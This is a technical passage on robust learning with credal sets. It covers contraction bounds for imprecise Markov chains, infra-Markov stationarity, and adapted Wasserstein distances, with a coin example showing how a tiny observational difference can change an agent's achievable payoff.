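With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and ρ = 0.6, the error is at most 0.0024, whereas the simple bound gives 0.099. For the machine, ρ is 1 − ε, because a working machine usually keeps working and a broken one never recovers. The formula then gives exactly the error in the earlier table.

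Even when ρ is small, the chain's later states can depend on where it started. If every one-step set contains all distributions, ρ is 0 because the sets are the same for every state, but nature can still keep the chain in its first state forever. The starting state no longer affects the guarantee, because nature could also have moved the chain to any other state.

Making the sets vaguer can therefore reduce the error. If, with probability 0.2, an arbitrary distribution replaces the one-step distribution, both D and ρ are multiplied by 0.8. In Škulj's example, this lowers the long-run bound from 0.125 to 0.077, but it also weakens the guarantees.

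### Contraction on infinite spaces

Total variation is often too strict for chains with infinitely many states. Appel and Kosoy prove a theorem for *infra-Markov chains* that uses KR distance instead. Let K(x) be the credal set for the next state after x, let K vary continuously with x, and choose a metric under which no two states are more than 1 apart. Suppose that for some c below 1, every pair of states satisfies

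Hausdorff distance between K(x) and K(y) ≤ c × (distance from x to y)

Then exactly one credal set is *stationary*, meaning that another step leaves it unchanged, and repeating the step from any initial credal set leads to it. The theorem covers infinite state spaces such as the whole numbers. If K always gives a single certain outcome, the theorem reduces to Banach's fixed-point theorem, which says that repeatedly applying a map that shrinks all distances leads to a unique fixed point.

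The contraction condition also limits the effect of errors in the learned chain. Suppose the learned one-step sets are within ε of the true ones, and let d be the distance between the two chains' stationary sets. Applying one step of the true chain to both stationary sets brings them within cd of each other, and using the learned chain instead for its own stationary set adds at most ε. Since neither stationary set changes when its own chain takes a step, d ≤ cd + ε, which gives d ≤ ε/(1 − c).

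For example, let the state be a number from 0 to 1. At each step the number halves, and then nature adds any amount from 0 to 0.2. Here c is ½, and the stationary set contains all distributions over [0, 0.4]. If the agent believes that nature can add up to 0.21, it calculates the interval as [0, 0.42]. The one-step error of 0.01 becomes a long-run error of 0.02, the largest the bound allows.

*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* proves a continuous-time version in which nature may switch between several Markov processes at any time. If every process brings any two distributions together at an exponential rate of at least λ in Wasserstein-1 distance, all initial credal sets converge at that rate to the same stationary set. If two such models have sets for a short time s that differ by at most cs, where c is now any constant, their stationary sets are at most c/λ apart.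 When the models have different rates, λ is the larger.

The paper's example has two states and two processes. The first process moves from state 0 to state 1 at rate 1 and back at rate 3, and the second moves from state 0 to state 1 at rate 3 and back at rate 1. Each process has λ = 4, and their long-run probabilities of state 1 are 0.25 and 0.75. The stationary set is the whole interval between these values, so the long-run probability remains uncertain even though the starting point no longer affects it. If a learner overestimates both rates from state 0 to state 1 by 0.1, its interval is about [0.268, 0.756]. The larger endpoint error is about 0.018, which is within the bound of 0.1/4.1, or about 0.024.

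The same paper shows that updating on evidence, which reweights all the distributions by the same positive likelihood, doesn't by itself bring them closer together when distance depends on the ratios of their probabilities. If one prior gives a fixed hypothesis twice the odds that another does, its odds are still twice as high after both are updated on the same evidence.

### An observation that reveals too much

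The bounds so far compare the same policy under two hypotheses. When an agent chooses a policy that uses its observations, a tiny difference between hypotheses can greatly change what the agent can achieve.

*The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* (2025) gives an example with two time steps. In the first process, the agent observes 0 and then the result of a fair coin toss, which counts as 1 for heads and −1 for tails. In the second, the first observation is instead δ if the coin will land heads and −δ if tails. For small δ, the distributions over histories are only δ apart in KR distance.

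Suppose that after the first observation, the agent can bet on the coin, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. In the first process, no policy earns more than 0 on average. In the second, the agent can bet on heads after a positive observation and on tails after a negative one, and always win. The highest average payoff is therefore 1 for every positive δ but 0 in the limit. An agent that has learned the second process when the first is true will calculate a guarantee of 1 but get 0 on average.

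The KR bound doesn't apply because the winning policy switches from one bet to the other at an observation of 0, which makes utility jump there. If the agent could change its stake by at most L for each unit of change in the observation, it would win at most Lδ on average.

A distance that avoids this problem has to account for what the agent knows at each step. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two processes is the smallest average distance between their histories over all *couplings*, which are ways of running the two processes side by side. In the example, the best coupling gives both processes the same coin result, so when the first process shows 0, the coupling has to pair it with δ or −δ according to a toss that hasn't happened yet.

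*All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) describes distances that rule this out. A coupling is *causal* if the second history up to any time depends on the first history only up to that time, apart from independent randomness. It is *bicausal* if the same also holds with the two histories swapped. The *adapted Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance over bicausal couplings. In the example, a bicausal coupling must pair the observation 0 with δ or −δ independently of the first process's coin result. After δ, the second process always gives heads, while the first gives heads or tails with equal probability, so the coin results are 1 apart on average. The adapted distance is therefore 1 + δ, which doesn't approach 0 as δ does.

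Several fields had independently defined such distances or notions of convergence. The economist Martin Hellwig, for instance, compared processes by the joint distribution of what has happened so far and the best prediction of what comes next. In the example, the prediction is still 50% after one process shows 0, but certain after the other shows ±δ. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prove that the same sequences of processes converge under all of these notions, as long as there are finitely many time steps. They also prove that no weaker notion makes every *optimal stopping* problem continuous. In these problems, an agent watches a process and decides when to stop, and its reward is a bounded continuous function of what it has seen.

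*The Wasserstein Space of Stochastic Processes in Continuous Time* (2025) extends the continuity of optimal stopping to continuous time. The proof uses a causal coupling to carry a plan from one process to another. As the agent watches the first process, it uses the coupling to generate a matching history of the second, without looking ahead, and decides when to stop by applying its plan for the second process to that history. If the matched histories are close, so are the rewards. *The Wasserstein space of stochastic processes* (2021) proves that in discrete time, the value of optimal stopping is Lipschitz in the adapted distance if the reward is Lipschitz. *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems with respect to the adapted Wasserstein distance* (Bartl and Wiesel, 2022) reports that earlier work had shown the same for the more general problems it studies, in which the agent acts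 at every step.

When two processes are close in adapted distance, their optimal values are close, but the same policy can have very different values in each. Suppose the coin always lands heads, and the first observation is 0.001 in the learned process and 0 in the true one. These processes are close in adapted distance. A policy that bets on heads after a positive observation and on tails otherwise is optimal in the learned process but always loses in the true one. To avoid this, the agent would have to transfer its policy as in the proof, by treating 0 as 0.001.

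The adapted distance between distributions defines a Hausdorff distance between credal sets. Each distribution in a credal set has a best value that the agent can achieve under it. When the minimax theorem applies to the agent's policies and nature's choices, the maximin value equals the lowest of these best values. If the best values are Lipschitz in the adapted distance, the maximin value is Lipschitz in the Hausdorff distance.

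The adapted distance is never smaller than the ordinary one, and it can be much larger, as the coin example shows. *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* (2024) gives upper bounds on it in terms of the ordinary distance. Any such bound needs a limit on how abruptly predictions can change with the observations, because in the example they go from certain tails to certain heads between −δ and δ. Adding noise to the observations makes this change gradual. If δ is 0.001 and the agent sees the first observation with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, its best bet wins only 0.008 on average.

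### Finitely many observations

The example can't arise if there are only finitely many possible observations and the distance between histories depends on when they first differ. The observations 0, δ and −δ are then three different symbols. Histories with different first symbols are as far apart as two histories can be, so the two processes aren't close even in KR distance. The agent can still learn a little about the coin from a symbol that matches it with probability ½ + δ, but then the agent wins only 2δ on average.

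Appel and Kosoy's sequential theory assumes finitely many actions and observations. Normalised discounted utility is 1-Lipschitz if the reward at each step depends only on the history up to that step. This is because histories that first differ at step t have the same rewards before then, and the remaining rewards have a total weight of γ^t. Each policy's guarantee therefore changes by at most the KR-based Hausdorff distance between its two credal sets, and the maximin value changes by at most the largest of these distances.

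An agent with a continuous sensor can get the same protection by rounding its readings. If it rounds to the nearest 0.01, observations of 0.001 and −0.001 both become 0 and no longer reveal the coin. A finer grid keeps more information but makes the distribution of readings harder to learn, because readings that differ only in the last digit count as entirely different. By the earlier rule of about 100 samples per outcome, reducing the expected total variation error for a single reading to 0.05 takes 10,000 samples for a sensor with 100 possible readings and a million for one with 10,000.
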